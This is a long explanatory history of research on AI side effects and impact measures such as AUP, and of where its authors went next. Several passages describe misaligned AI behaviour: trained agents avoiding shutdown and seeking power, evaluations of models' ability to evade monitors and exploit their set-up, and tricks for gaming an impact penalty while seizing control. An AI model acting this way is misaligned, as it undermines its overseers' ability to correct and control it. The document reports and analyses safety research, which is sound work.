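Here $h$ is the set of activations at a chosen layer while the model processes the user's prompt. $h_{+}$ and $h_{-}$ are the activations at the same layer for two contrasting texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and $c$ sets the size of the change. The experimenter runs the model once on each text, subtracts $h_{-}$ from $h_{+}$, multiplies the difference by $c$ and adds the result to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. The later layers then use the altered activations.

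In one demonstration, the prompt was the beginning of a sentence in which someone explains why they hate another person. The unaltered model continued with insults. When the team added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector at the sixth layer with $c = 5$, the model continued the same prompt with declarations of affection. A vector made from "weddings" and a blank space made the model bring up weddings in an unrelated conversation.

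Choosing the layer and the strength took trial and error, and setting the strength too high could make the text incoherent. The method still needed far less work than AUP, since making a steering vector takes two short texts and no training. Gavin Leech, who had helped build some of the gridworlds on which Turner tested AUP, co-authored the resulting paper.

Later versions of the paper tested larger models, including Meta's LLaMA-3. The technique set records at turning negative text positive and making text less toxic, and the models did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. Other researchers had introduced the term "steering vector" in 2022, but Turner's team did much to popularize the method. Dozens of papers built on it in 2023 and 2024, more than any work on impact measures had drawn so quickly.

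### Google DeepMind and the negative result

After finishing his doctorate in 2022, Turner moved to Berkeley for a postdoc at CHAI. In November 2023 he joined Google DeepMind, where Krakovna also worked, as a research scientist. By then he had left side effects and worked on three other subjects in turn, so the new job can't be why he stopped working on impact measures.

At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to use steering to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, Google's main language model. This time they trained the vectors on pairs of better and worse answers. On early versions of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But on an updated version, written instructions in the prompt worked much better than before and the vectors no longer beat them, so the team ended the project.

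In this case, a steering vector offered nothing that a user couldn't get by asking, which doesn't mean that steering has no effect on large models. The comparison was a harder test than the GPT-2-XL demonstrations, because GPT-2-XL is an old model that follows instructions badly, which makes prompting a weak baseline. The result leaves open whether steering is useful where prompts fail, for example when a model conceals information.

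From November 2024 to September 2025 Turner worked on consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of a prompt. In one example, the question is whether 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, and the prompt begins with a remark that a maths expert usually picks 5. The researchers run the model on the question with and without the remark, then train it so that its internal activations with the remark match those without it. The training targets come from the model itself, so nobody has to write new example answers. The method made models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to flatter users or comply with prompts designed to get around their safety training.

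Turner also kept supervising researchers through MATS. One of their projects, gradient routing, limits which parts of a network can learn from which data. Developers can then confine a dangerous ability to one region and delete that region later. None of these projects was about side effects.

### Turner's departure in 2026

Turner left Google DeepMind over military contracts. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he described spending several months trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He organized a petition that received about 250 signatures. He also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and sent them to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, who passed them to senior policy staff. Google signed the contract anyway in late April. Turner wrote that he could not continue working there after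 this.

The exact date he left is unclear. On 4 May, Fortune (2026) still described him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) dated his essay to 15 July, by which time he had left. He wrote that he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

Turner still had no reported new employer on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) called him a former Google DeepMind scientist. At a summit that day, he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, which he described as an intuitive judgement and not the output of a model. He wanted the leading companies, but not smaller ones, to slow their largest training runs so that safety research could catch up. His main work had now changed at least five times since AUP, and this was the first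 change from research to public campaigning.

### Krakovna's move to capability evaluations

Krakovna stayed at DeepMind but changed topic. In 2023 she and her colleague János Kramár published *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, which built on Turner's theorems. Turner had considered all possible reward functions, but training rules most of them out. Krakovna and Kramár asked whether the tendency to seek power still holds among the goals that remain.

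They defined the set of goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent ends up with one of them. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. The training rewards didn't cover the outcomes there, so swapping the values a goal assigns to those outcomes doesn't change whether it fits the training data. In the earlier example with shutdown and three rooms, three quarters of the compatible goals would still favour staying on. The paper concludes that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

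The conclusion assumes that the agent has a single goal, which shard theory denies. It also assumes that the new situation is so unlike training that the agent has learned nothing relevant. An agent that had often accepted shutdown in training might continue to accept it. Krakovna and Kramár presented the result as holding under simplifying assumptions, so it is better read as a reason to test real systems than as a prediction of their behavior.

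Krakovna next worked on testing real systems. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) tested how well Google's Gemini models could persuade and deceive, hack, copy themselves to other computers, and reason about and change their own set-up. She was one of more than twenty authors. Three of the others, Kumar, Shah, and Anca Dragan, had also written main papers on side effects. Dragan had co-written the Berkeley paper on inferring preferences from the state of a room.

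In 2025, Mary Phuong, Krakovna, Shah and six colleagues published a more specialized set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The paper is about scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend. The researchers reasoned that to scheme successfully, a model needs both stealth, the ability to get around the people and programs that monitor it, and situational awareness, the ability to understand its own situation well enough to exploit it.

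They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, in which the model acts as an agent with access to files and software tools. Some of the situational awareness tasks require the model to discover facts about how it is running by exploring, as a scheming model would, and then use them. For example, it may have to find out how often someone reviews its actions or change the limit on how much text it can handle.

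The tests measure only whether a model can do these things, which allows a simple safety argument. If a model fails the tests even when it is trying to pass, it almost certainly lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming in real use, so the developer does not need to know its motives. The researchers found that none of the leading models they tested in 2025 showed worrying levels of either ability.

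This kind of argument holds only until a model passes the tests. In November 2025 Google reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded almost every time on three of the situational awareness tasks that no earlier model could reliably solve. It performed about as well on stealth as its predecessor. Once developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable, they have to show that it won't use its abilities or that monitoring would catch it if it did.

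The evaluation work has little in common with relative reachability beyond a concern with what agents might do unprompted. An impact measure is meant to change how an agent behaves, while a capability evaluation only helps developers judge whether there is cause for concern. A company can evaluate a model it is about to release, however it was trained. Relative reachability needed a list of possible states and a way to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing, and neither exists for a language model with access to the internet.

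### The other authors at DeepMind

Shah finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2020, joined DeepMind and went on to lead its work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Shah has worked there on goal misgeneralization and on the two papers about dangerous capabilities. Dragan joined the company later and became its head of AI safety and alignment.

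After Turner joined in 2023, Google DeepMind employed people from three of the six author groups. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's 2025 overview of how to make advanced AI safe, lists Shah as first author and Turner, Krakovna, Legg and Dragan among the co-authors. So five of the twenty people who wrote the main papers on side effects and mild optimization were working at one company, with far more computing power and money than they had in 2019. The overview discusses limited optimization, but none of the five returned to impact measures as a main line of research.

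Legg became the company's chief AGI scientist. Orseau also stayed, and returned to his long-standing interest in search algorithms. His work there included Levin tree search, which solves puzzles by using a learned guide to decide which moves to explore first, and guarantees a limit on how many it will have to try. The latest of this work considered here is from 2023, so he may have moved since.

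Kumar was still contributing to DeepMind's safety work when the 2024 evaluations came out, but it is unclear what he did after that. There is even less information about the later work of Martic, who had helped with DeepMind's early research on learning from human preferences before the side effects papers. Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the future tasks paper, left DeepMind and later worked on AI governance at OpenAI, which he left in 2024.

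### The authors from Oxford and MIRI

Armstrong left FHI and co-founded Aligned AI, an Oxford company, with Rebecca Gorman. He announced the move in early 2022, two years before FHI closed. The company works on getting systems to apply concepts sensibly in situations their training did not cover, which it calls concept extrapolation. One of its test problems was a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent that has learned to run right will ignore a coin placed elsewhere, much as Turner's mouse ran to the corner.

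The new topic addressed a concern Armstrong had worked on for years, which was what an AI does when its instructions don't settle how it should act. Low impact was one answer, because it limits the damage from a wrong guess. Concept extrapolation tries to improve the guess. A company also needs customers, and software that classifies images correctly in new conditions is easier to sell than software that does less.

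Levinstein, a philosopher, became a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In 2023 he and Daniel Herrmann examined methods meant to detect from a language model's activations whether it believes what it is writing. They found that the methods failed to generalize even to simple changes, such as adding "not" to the test sentences. In 2025 his name appeared in a list of people from Anthropic, which suggests that he worked with or for the company, but doesn't show what post he held or whether he had given up the professorship.

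After MIRI, Taylor worked with the Median Group, a small research group that built models of when advanced AI might arrive. Taylor also wrote about philosophy and the social world around AI safety. There is no sign that Taylor, who had been the only specialist in mild optimization, did further technical work on quantilizers.

Critch stayed at CHAI for several years and worked on risks that arise when many AI systems and companies interact, even if each system does what its owner wants. In 2022 he co-founded Encultured AI, which began as a video game company and later turned to health care. He also stayed in contact with people who worked on side effects after leaving MIRI, and co-authored Turner's 2021 paper on power-seeking. It is unclear what LaVictoire did after 2017.

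### The authors from Berkeley, Oregon State and the Partnership on AI

Hadfield-Menell had never worked mainly on side effects, but in 2020 he and Simon Zhuang published *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which states the problem precisely. They imagined a person who cares about several things, and an AI whose reward mentions only some of them. If the things compete for limited resources, the AI gains by taking resources away from whatever the reward leaves out. They worked out when this makes the person's overall welfare fall without limit. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell joined the faculty at MIT and set up a research group on alignment, which turned to the weaknesses of training on human feedback and to ways of finding hidden flaws in models.

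Tadepalli remained a professor at Oregon State and co-authored both of Turner's main papers on power-seeking. His involvement in the topic seems to have depended on Turner, the student who had brought it to Oregon State. After Turner finished the doctorate in 2022, Tadepalli continued his broader work on reinforcement learning and planning.

Ratzlaff, Turner's co-lead author on the SafeLife experiments with AUP, moved to Intel Labs and worked on models that handle both images and text. In 2024 he and his colleagues used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs, to reduce biased descriptions of people. Turner had also come to use activation steering, though the two had not worked together again.

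Wainwright went from the Partnership on AI to OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model that was trained on people's ratings of its answers and became the basis for ChatGPT. This method indirectly addresses the problem behind SafeLife. A designer who cannot write down everything people care about can ask people to compare examples and train the model on their choices. Wainwright later left OpenAI, and in June 2024 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without fear of punishment.

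Eckersley, who co-wrote SafeLife, left the Partnership on AI and founded the AI Objectives Institute in 2021. It studied how AI might help or distort markets, governments and other institutions that pursue goals on people's behalf. Eckersley died in September 2022.

### Employer changes and topic changes

Of the sixteen researchers in the table, at least eleven changed employer and at least fourteen changed topic. Ten changed both, and four changed topic but kept the same employer. LaVictoire changed employer, but there is no clear record of a later topic, and it is unclear whether Martic changed either. No one is known to have moved to a new employer and kept impact measures or mild optimization as their main topic.

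Employer changes were less important than they appear from the totals. Turner, Shah, Hadfield-Menell and Ratzlaff were doctoral students when they worked on side effects, and students nearly always leave when they finish, whatever they think of their topic. Without those four, there were seven employer changes among twelve people.

The order of events is clear for only six of the researchers, all of whom took up another subject before leaving their employer or without leaving at all. Taylor turned to other problems in the autumn of 2016 and left MIRI the following year. Turner took up shard theory in February 2022 while still at Oregon State. Krakovna, Orseau and Kumar changed topic inside DeepMind, and Tadepalli did so at Oregon State. Armstrong had probably also moved on before he left FHI, since about two years passed between the last posts on low impact and the announcement of Aligned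 AI.

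## What researchers said about the approach

In March 2019, Oliver Habryka recommended a Long-Term Future Fund grant for Turner's thesis. But in the fund's report on that round, Habryka called it "very unlikely" that research on impact measures would bring much concrete progress on the core problems of AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Other researchers Habryka had spoken to agreed.

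Habryka asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked rather than of his research topic. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, started on an open problem before finishing the usual background reading, and posted early ideas for others to criticize. Habryka wanted more people to do the same.

Habryka also thought the research could do some harm, by drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions" into the field. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited about Turner's work. Without their enthusiasm, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none. He wrote that he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own opinion in this case.

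This is weak evidence against impact measures, because Habryka gave almost no argument for the prediction and then acted on other people's opinions. But it shows that informed people already disagreed about the topic when Turner had been working on it for about a year, before the researchers left.

### Two reasons for pessimism

A few weeks later, Turner quoted Habryka's prediction on LessWrong and asked for the reasons behind it. He said he would reply only to clarify answers, not to argue. He also pointed out that the prediction could mean either that nobody would ever find an impact measure that works, or that even a perfect one would not help much. A better formula would answer only the first objection.

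Turner gave himself five minutes to write down reasons for pessimism that he shared or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably hold. Several were about tractability. A measure strict enough to be safe might leave the agent unable to do anything useful. A clean measure might exist only for very powerful agents. An agent worse than a person at predicting the future might not notice that an action will have a large impact.

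Most of the list was about usefulness. No one would learn how to give an AI human values from a working impact measure. The measure would also use computing power and staff time, which gives competing companies a reason to leave it out. Training could also take longer if designers began with a very cautious agent and gradually relaxed the penalty.

Turner worried most about a world in which people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. Impact measures would matter most there, since nobody could rely on the AI's goals. But everyone would have to keep using them until someone found a permanent solution, and the first developer to relax the penalty too far, or drop it, could cause a catastrophe. A safety method that works every time for a careful developer may therefore still fail to protect the world. As an invented example, if twenty developers each had an independent 2% chance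 per year of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them would make it is about 33% in the first year and 87% within five years.

### Christiano's argument about gradual loss of control

The last item on Turner's list came from Paul Christiano. Christiano expected AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people had little idea what was going on and could get almost nothing done without AI. They would gradually lose the ability to choose where things were heading. He thought this might end in a sudden disaster, but not because someone wanted an AI to have a small impact and it had a large one.

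People in that situation would want AI to have large impacts, because they would need help designing and enforcing agreements, negotiating, improving institutions and building better AI. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the good ones. For example, an AI that redesigns a country's tax system well may change as much as one that redesigns it badly. A penalty on the amount of change would then apply equally to both, so a penalty heavy enough to prevent the bad reform would also prevent the good one.

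Christiano described one situation in which low impact would be the right aim, where everyone could build an AI that would transform the world, all have agreed not to, and the main danger is that someone will do it by accident. He considered this situation coherent and worth planning for, but quite unlikely. He acknowledged that someone with very little faith in other kinds of alignment research could see it as the best hope.

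AUP partly addresses Christiano's scenario because it penalizes changes in an agent's own abilities, not the amount of change in the world. An AI that slowly took control away from people would be gaining ability, which AUP is supposed to prevent. But the scenario could happen without any single AI gaining much ability. Thousands of systems could each do a limited job for a different owner, and people could still end up unable to understand or steer the result. Turner accepted this, and wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how limiting any single agent would stop the world from gradually going wrong.

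The strength of the argument depends on what the main danger will be. An impact penalty directly addresses the risk that one agent suddenly does something irreversible, but even a perfect penalty would not address the risk that people hand over control a little at a time.

### Whether a good formula exists

Turner was much more confident at first. The grant application said that AUP went "a long way" towards defining impact and towards building an AI that makes a few thousand paperclips and then stops. In the 2018 post that introduced AUP, he predicted that the method would be harder to apply to weak agents but would become fully robust at some point before human-level intelligence. He reasoned that a more intelligent agent would better understand how its abilities depend on one another.

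Readers of the post were impressed but found several problems. One was that the agent might never do anything. The 2018 version gave the agent an impact budget, measured in units of a small reference action such as making one paperclip, and the agent would never choose an action that exceeded the whole budget. Suppose making a paperclip changes the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals by 0.001 on average, and the budget is ten such units, or 0.01. Suppose also that the agent can fully achieve every goal while it is on, for a score of 1, and none once it is off. An action that makes people two percentage points more likely to switch it off then has an impact of 0.02, twice the budget. Almost any useful action might alarm someone enough to raise the chance of shutdown by that much.

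Turner saw the same sensitivity as an advantage, because an agent that avoids alarming people will avoid most of what they would object to. The critic thought it would be hard for any measure to meet all three conditions of working without information about human values, preventing every catastrophe and leaving the agent able to do useful work. A penalty that forbids every action meets the first two conditions but prevents useful work.

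Another objection was that AUP can't distinguish an off-switch from an obstacle that people would like the agent to remove. AUP agents leave the off-switch alone because disabling it would increase their abilities. But in a gridworld, the switch and the obstacle are both just squares that stop the agent, so AUP treats them the same way. To behave correctly in both cases, the agent would need to know where the obstacle came from, and the penalty doesn't provide that information.

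Readers also looked for ways an agent could evade the penalty. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps of work to seize control. It first builds a device that will delay it by one step later for every step it works now. Each step of work then brings control one step closer but also adds one step of waiting, so the agent's abilities are the same as if it had done nothing, and the penalty is zero. After 100 steps the work is finished, and the agent only has to wait, which incurs no penalty.

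Turner had expected tricks of this kind and proposed an extra rule, which heavily penalizes any action that doesn't make the agent's own task more achievable than doing nothing would. Building the delay device doesn't help make paperclips, so the rule should forbid it.

This led to a more general disagreement about what such repairs prove. One critic described the discussion as a repeating pattern. The critic would find something strange about AUP, Turner would reply that another part of the design handled it, and the critic would answer that there was no reason to think the design captured the underlying idea. If it didn't, the critic argued, there was probably another failure that nobody had thought of yet. An argument covering all possible cases would have changed the critic's mind, but more solved examples would not. Turner, by contrast, gave the success of earlier repairs in 2020 as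 one reason to think that later problems would have solutions too.

### The case for the research

Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong writer, replied to the sceptics in *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*. He suggested that critics might be faulting impact measures for not doing something their supporters had never intended. One of the four possible benefits was "deconfusion", MIRI's term for making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI's example was infinity. A child who hears that infinity plus eight is still infinity may ask what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts that students can now learn.

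On impact, Barnett valued the distinction between a change in the world and a change in what someone is able to do. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but leaves nearly everyone as well off as before, while the same bomb in a city ruins people's lives. Earlier definitions of impact counted physical changes, so they needed a further explanation of why most of those changes don't matter. The idea behind AUP starts from what people and agents lose or gain. Barnett thought this idea could also help researchers see how impact relates to mild optimization, corrigibility and safe shutdown.

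Another defence was to find a new use for the formula. An impact penalty is part of the goal that designers write down, so it does nothing if training produces an AI that pursues some other goal. Evan Hubinger, who later evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, proposed using the mathematics of AUP to test the training method, by measuring how much it helps with each of many different goals. AUP averages these changes, but Hubinger was interested in their spread. If a method improves results by 10 for paperclips and 10 for human welfare, the spread is zero and the method is neutral. If it improves results by 20 for paperclips and 0 for human welfare, the average is still 10, but the method favours paperclips.

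A reader pointed out that this doesn't account for goals that effort can't advance. For example, no method will produce more perpetual motion machines, however neutral it is, so including that goal would make every method look biased. Adjusting each score for how achievable the goal is might fix the problem, but the reader wasn't sure how to do it.

LessWrong users judged AUP again about a year later, when they reviewed the site's best posts of 2018. Two wrote that Turner had taken impact measures further than they had thought possible, and one of them gave relative reachability some of the credit. A third opposed including the post in a collection of the year's best. Turner also criticized the post in his own review, mainly for its writing. He had spent much of the year thinking about why it explained its ideas badly. He still thought that an equation with exactly the right properties probably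 existed.

*Reframing Impact*, Turner's second attempt at explaining the ideas, partly won over Habryka, a prominent sceptic. He selected it to be featured on LessWrong and wrote that it had helped him think about AI alignment from a new perspective, but he had not withdrawn his 2019 prediction. An idea can teach people about a problem without being part of the solution, and Barnett had argued something close to this.

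### Turner's position in 2020 and 2021

Turner was two years into his work on impact measures when he finished *Reframing Impact*, which explained the work in detail to a general audience. Near the end, he wrote that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He repeated three of the reasons from the 2019 list: competitive pressure, the danger that one developer drops the penalty, and Christiano's gradual loss of control.

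Around the same time, he also wrote that researchers were "plausibly quite close to the impact measurement endgame". The two statements are compatible, because one is about whether an impact measure would be useful and the other about whether someone could find one. By then Turner had a simpler version of AUP in mind, which drops the auxiliary goals and measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal:

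$$r(a) - \big| Q_r(a) - Q_r(\varnothing) \big|$$

The symbols are the same as in the original formula, but $Q_r$ now measures how well the agent could do at its own task. The agent should achieve its goal without becoming more able to achieve it. If it can collect 10 from its present position and could collect 100 after taking over the planet, the penalty for the takeover is about 90.

Turner thought this might be enough if, as he had conjectured, misaligned agents cause catastrophes because they seek power. But he saw a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula could express the idea. For instance, an agent might build a machine that detects when the agent is idle and changes what happens next, which would distort the comparison with doing nothing.

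In the discussion that followed, one participant, apparently Krakovna, objected that the agent's own reward is the wrong thing to measure, because it usually isn't a good approximation of what people want, and if it were, they wouldn't need an impact measure. Another participant thought some of the dispute was about words. Krakovna seemed to be criticizing measures of how much an agent changes the world, while Turner no longer thought of AUP that way. The participant suggested renaming AUP if it isn't about limiting an agent's effect on the world.

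Turner set out his views most clearly in 2020, in response to an interview with Rohin Shah and another AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris. Both were pessimistic about using impact measures in very advanced AI. Shlegeris didn't see how the approach would scale up, or what story motivated people to work on it. Shah described one possible plan, in which researchers first work out what an impact measure should do. Developers would add it wherever they specify an AI's goal, telling the AI to pursue X without changing its ability to pursue Y, Z and so on. Turner thought this was reasonable as such plans go, but he wasn't optimistic about it either.

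He agreed with them about the use but disagreed about the research. Work on AUP kept producing surprising results, such as its success in SafeLife with a single random goal and the first theorems about power-seeking. He also thought the ideal was already clear, and that the uncertainty was about whether there was a clean way to implement it.

The theorems are his best example of deconfusion. Some people had argued that AI would not seek power, since chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet, and others that it would, since intelligent animals gain resources and thrive. Neither argument is very informative about an agent that is very good at pursuing an arbitrary goal. Once Turner had defined power mathematically, researchers could ask for what share of possible goals an agent has a reason to seek it, and then argue about whether real training produces goals like those. This made the debate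 clearer, even though Turner later had doubts about the theorems.

Turner, then a doctoral student, also had a personal reason. He described the subject as being, for him, on the edge of what was both publishable and useful in the long term. He added that he might change direction when he finished his doctorate in about two years, or sooner, or not at all. This was almost two years before he encountered shard theory.

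In 2021 someone asked Turner whether the point of low-impact AI was to let people build systems with bad goals, watch them fail, and fix the mistakes. He thought this was roughly right for small-scale uses. A warehouse robot with a badly specified goal might drive to a distant corner instead of smashing furniture, and the owner could then correct it. For AI powerful enough to transform society, he was less sure the method would be feasible or even desirable, and he was not optimistic about it.

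### Turner's verdict in 2022

Turner became much more critical of the approach in the summer of 2022, when he looked back on his doctorate. He wrote that AUP was "pointless for AGI alignment", although he still thought the SafeLife result was remarkable. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

By then he had been working on shard theory for several months. He noticed that as he became more hopeful about it, he became more pessimistic about AUP and several other people's proposals, even though shard theory "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to any of them.

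Turner said he had held on to the thought that the older approaches might work because he had not wanted to admit how confused he was about alignment. Once he had another reason for hope, he said, he could admit that he had very little hope for the older approaches. If this is right, the 2022 verdict is the more honest one, and it came late because he had nothing to replace AUP with.

But enthusiasm for a new idea can also make an old one look worse than it is, and that would feel similar to the person experiencing it. His statement doesn't show which explanation is right, and Turner offered his own only as a suspicion. His change of mood in 2022 is therefore poor evidence about impact measures. His objections from 2019 and 2020 are better evidence, because he gave reasons that others could check and published them while he still had a strong incentive to defend the topic.

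Turner had serious doubts about the use of impact measures by April 2019, but he continued the work until June 2022. In the 2022 post, he blamed a preference for comfortable problems. Proving theorems in an area with clear boundaries felt good, whether or not they were important. In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan, a researcher at Berkeley, had suggested that Turner draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem and how its parts fit together. The idea made Turner uncomfortable, and he decided to read more papers instead. By 2022, he thought this had been an excuse.

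He also said he had worried about upvotes and about critics finding flaws in his arguments, which had led him to prefer work he could defend. Impact measures suited him because he could test them in a gridworld and see whether they worked, which made them easier to defend than claims about how to make advanced AI safe.

### Krakovna's agreement

Krakovna replied to Turner's post in a LessWrong comment, saying she agreed that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and that she, too, had moved on from the topic. She and Turner had previously disagreed about how to design an impact measure.

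The two judgements are not independent, which makes their agreement less informative. The two researchers had read each other's drafts for years, and Krakovna was responding to a friendly colleague who had just given the same opinion. She did not explain her judgement. She also made it only briefly, in a comment mainly about something else, so she may not have meant it as a considered verdict on her own research.

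She was more interested in why Turner regretted the work on power-seeking, which she considered quite useful. Turner suggested imagining that someone has solved the alignment problem and asking whether, in hindsight, it seems plausible that they would have failed without that work. He thought not, though he warned that this framing can make almost any research look unimportant.

Krakovna thought it plausible that researchers might use Turner's definitions to build systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within safe limits. Turner's work had also helped her persuade machine learning researchers at DeepMind when she explained why an AI might want to avoid being switched off, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference than the informal essay people had used before.

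By this standard, impact measures achieved something even if nobody ever uses one, because they led to the work on power-seeking. But that work also gave both researchers a reason to move on, since they could pursue what they considered the most valuable part of the subject without working on impact measures.

### The effect of language models

By October 2024, Turner had a different reason for thinking the original work was out of date. In 2018 he had expected a longer path to advanced AI, with agents learning by trial and error in simulated games and then in robots. Instead, the most capable systems learned from human language. He now found the old examples "quaint". A robot controlled by a language model would understand that someone wanted a clean room, and it would be very unlikely to break the vases just because the request hadn't mentioned them. It might still break one by accident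 if it wrongly predicted the effects of its movements.

This answers only part of the original problem, because an AI that understands what people want can avoid side effects but won't necessarily do so. The cleaning robot of 2016 broke the vase because of its reward, not because it misunderstood a request. A language model trained further with rewards for finishing tasks could know that people want their vases intact and still learn to break them if that earns more reward.

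Turner also still had some hope for the method itself. He wanted AI agents to check with him before doing anything with large consequences, and he thought AUP might help train them to do so. The agent would have an extra component that estimates how well it could achieve various goals from its current situation. A large expected change in those estimates could signal that the agent should stop and ask. The original version of AUP was instead meant to make the agent avoid such actions by itself.

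Turner immediately raised the obvious alternative of telling the agent in plain words to check first. If the agent does so reliably, the AUP formula is unnecessary. AUP would have an advantage only where instructions fail, such as when an agent doesn't realize that an action is important or has a reason to pretend it isn't. Turner reported no experiments on this.

### Which judgements came before a change of topic

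Four of the twenty researchers who wrote the main papers are known to have said publicly whether the approach, or the agenda that contained it, was likely to work. The table shows what each was doing when they said it.

| Author | Date | Judgement | Work on the topic at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | After 2016 | The problems in MIRI's agenda were very hard and poorly suited to theory | Stopped |
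| Turner | 2019 to 2021 | Doubtful for advanced AI, worthwhile as research | Main subject, later alongside power-seeking |
| Shah | 2020 | Pessimistic about use in advanced AI | One paper, published in 2019 |
| Turner | 2022 | Pointless for aligning AGI | Ending, after the move to shard theory |
| Krakovna | 2022 | Not very useful, apart from clearing up confusion | Stopped |

Turner is the only one of these researchers who clearly expressed doubts about the approach while it was still his main topic. He did so almost three years before he stopped working on it, and he stopped only when he had found something he liked better. The doubts were therefore not an excuse he invented afterwards, but they also don't fully explain why he stopped.

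Krakovna doesn't say in her comment when her doubts began. She was still proposing a better penalty in the 2020 paper on future tasks, so she presumably thought the problem was worth solving then. She could have lost confidence at any time in the next two years, before or after she turned to other work.

Habryka, Christiano and Shlegeris gave their opinions from outside the field. Their doubts are easier to trust in one respect, because none of them had a career in impact measures to protect or leave. But each had less experience with the details than the people doing the work, and two of the LessWrong reviewers admitted that Turner had already achieved more than they had thought possible.

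None of the other sixteen authors is known to have given a public verdict on the approach, including three of the six repeat authors who were not managers or lead authors: Orseau, Martic and Tadepalli. Armstrong published a serious loophole in penalties on gaining ability, but finding a flaw in one design does not mean he thought the whole approach was hopeless, and he had spent years looking for flaws in his own proposals. Most of the others wrote a single paper on the subject as part of a broader career, so they had no particular reason to announce that they would not write another.

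## Work that continued after the early authors left

While the authors at DeepMind, Oregon State and Berkeley moved to other subjects, researchers elsewhere kept publishing on side effects. Most of them came from planning and reinforcement learning, which study how an agent can find a good sequence of actions. They are a rough comparison group, because if the topic had run out of answerable questions, they should have got stuck too.

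### Asking permission

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), by Zhang, Durfee and Singh at the University of Michigan, describes an agent that changes only what its user has allowed it to change. The agent has a list of features of its surroundings, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. It knows that it may change some of them and must not change others. It doesn't know whether the user would mind if it changed the rest, so it leaves those alone unless the user gives permission.

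This rule can force the agent into a long detour, or leave it with no way to do the task at all. Asking about every feature would wear the user out, so the agent asks a single question about at most $k$ features. It chooses them in three steps:

1. It finds the best route on the assumption that the user would allow everything. It then finds the best route if the features that the first one disturbs are off limits, and continues until it has every route that could be best under some set of answers.
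2. It ignores any feature that none of these routes would change. There is no point in asking about a box that is never in the way.
3. For each question it could ask, it imagines the answers that would make it most regret not having asked something else. It picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

The regret of a question $q$ is

$$\text{regret}(q) = \max_{\pi}\big[V(\pi) - V_q(\pi)\big]$$

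Here $\pi$ is any route from the first step that changes at most $k$ features, and $V(\pi)$ is its value. $V_q(\pi)$ is the highest value the agent could achieve if the user allows only the changes that $\pi$ needs and the agent has asked only about $q$.

Suppose a robot can reach a switch in 4 steps by crossing a carpet, 6 by opening a door and moving a box, 9 by opening the door and walking around the box, or 12 without disturbing anything. It may ask about two features. The scene is adapted from the paper, but the numbers are invented.

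| Question | Worst case | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | The user would allow the door and the box, but not the carpet | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Carpet and box | The user would allow the door and the box, but not the carpet | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Door and box | The user would allow only the carpet | 12 − 4 = 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door because, whatever the answers, it will end up at most 3 steps behind where a better question would have put it.

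Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid. A simulated robot had to reach a switch in the opposite corner. The grid had ten randomly placed carpets, and the robot wasn't told whether the user minded dirt on any of them. It received no penalty for walking on a carpet and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for each bare cell, so it usually favored the carpets. The left column and the top row had no carpets, so there was always a safe route.

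The method always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and it took much less computing time when the questions were longer. A simpler method, which builds up the question greedily, often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant, and it was small when the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

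The agent needs a complete model of its environment, and exact planning becomes impractical when that environment is large. Shortcuts in choosing which question to ask the user can waste the user's time, but they don't make the agent less safe, because it still changes only what it has permission to change.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh turned to the case where the agent has no permitted way to do its task. The agent then asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

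### Learning from feedback

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, used the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. Its designers gave it everything it needed to move boxes quickly but never thought about rugs, so the robot can't ask about a problem it doesn't know exists.

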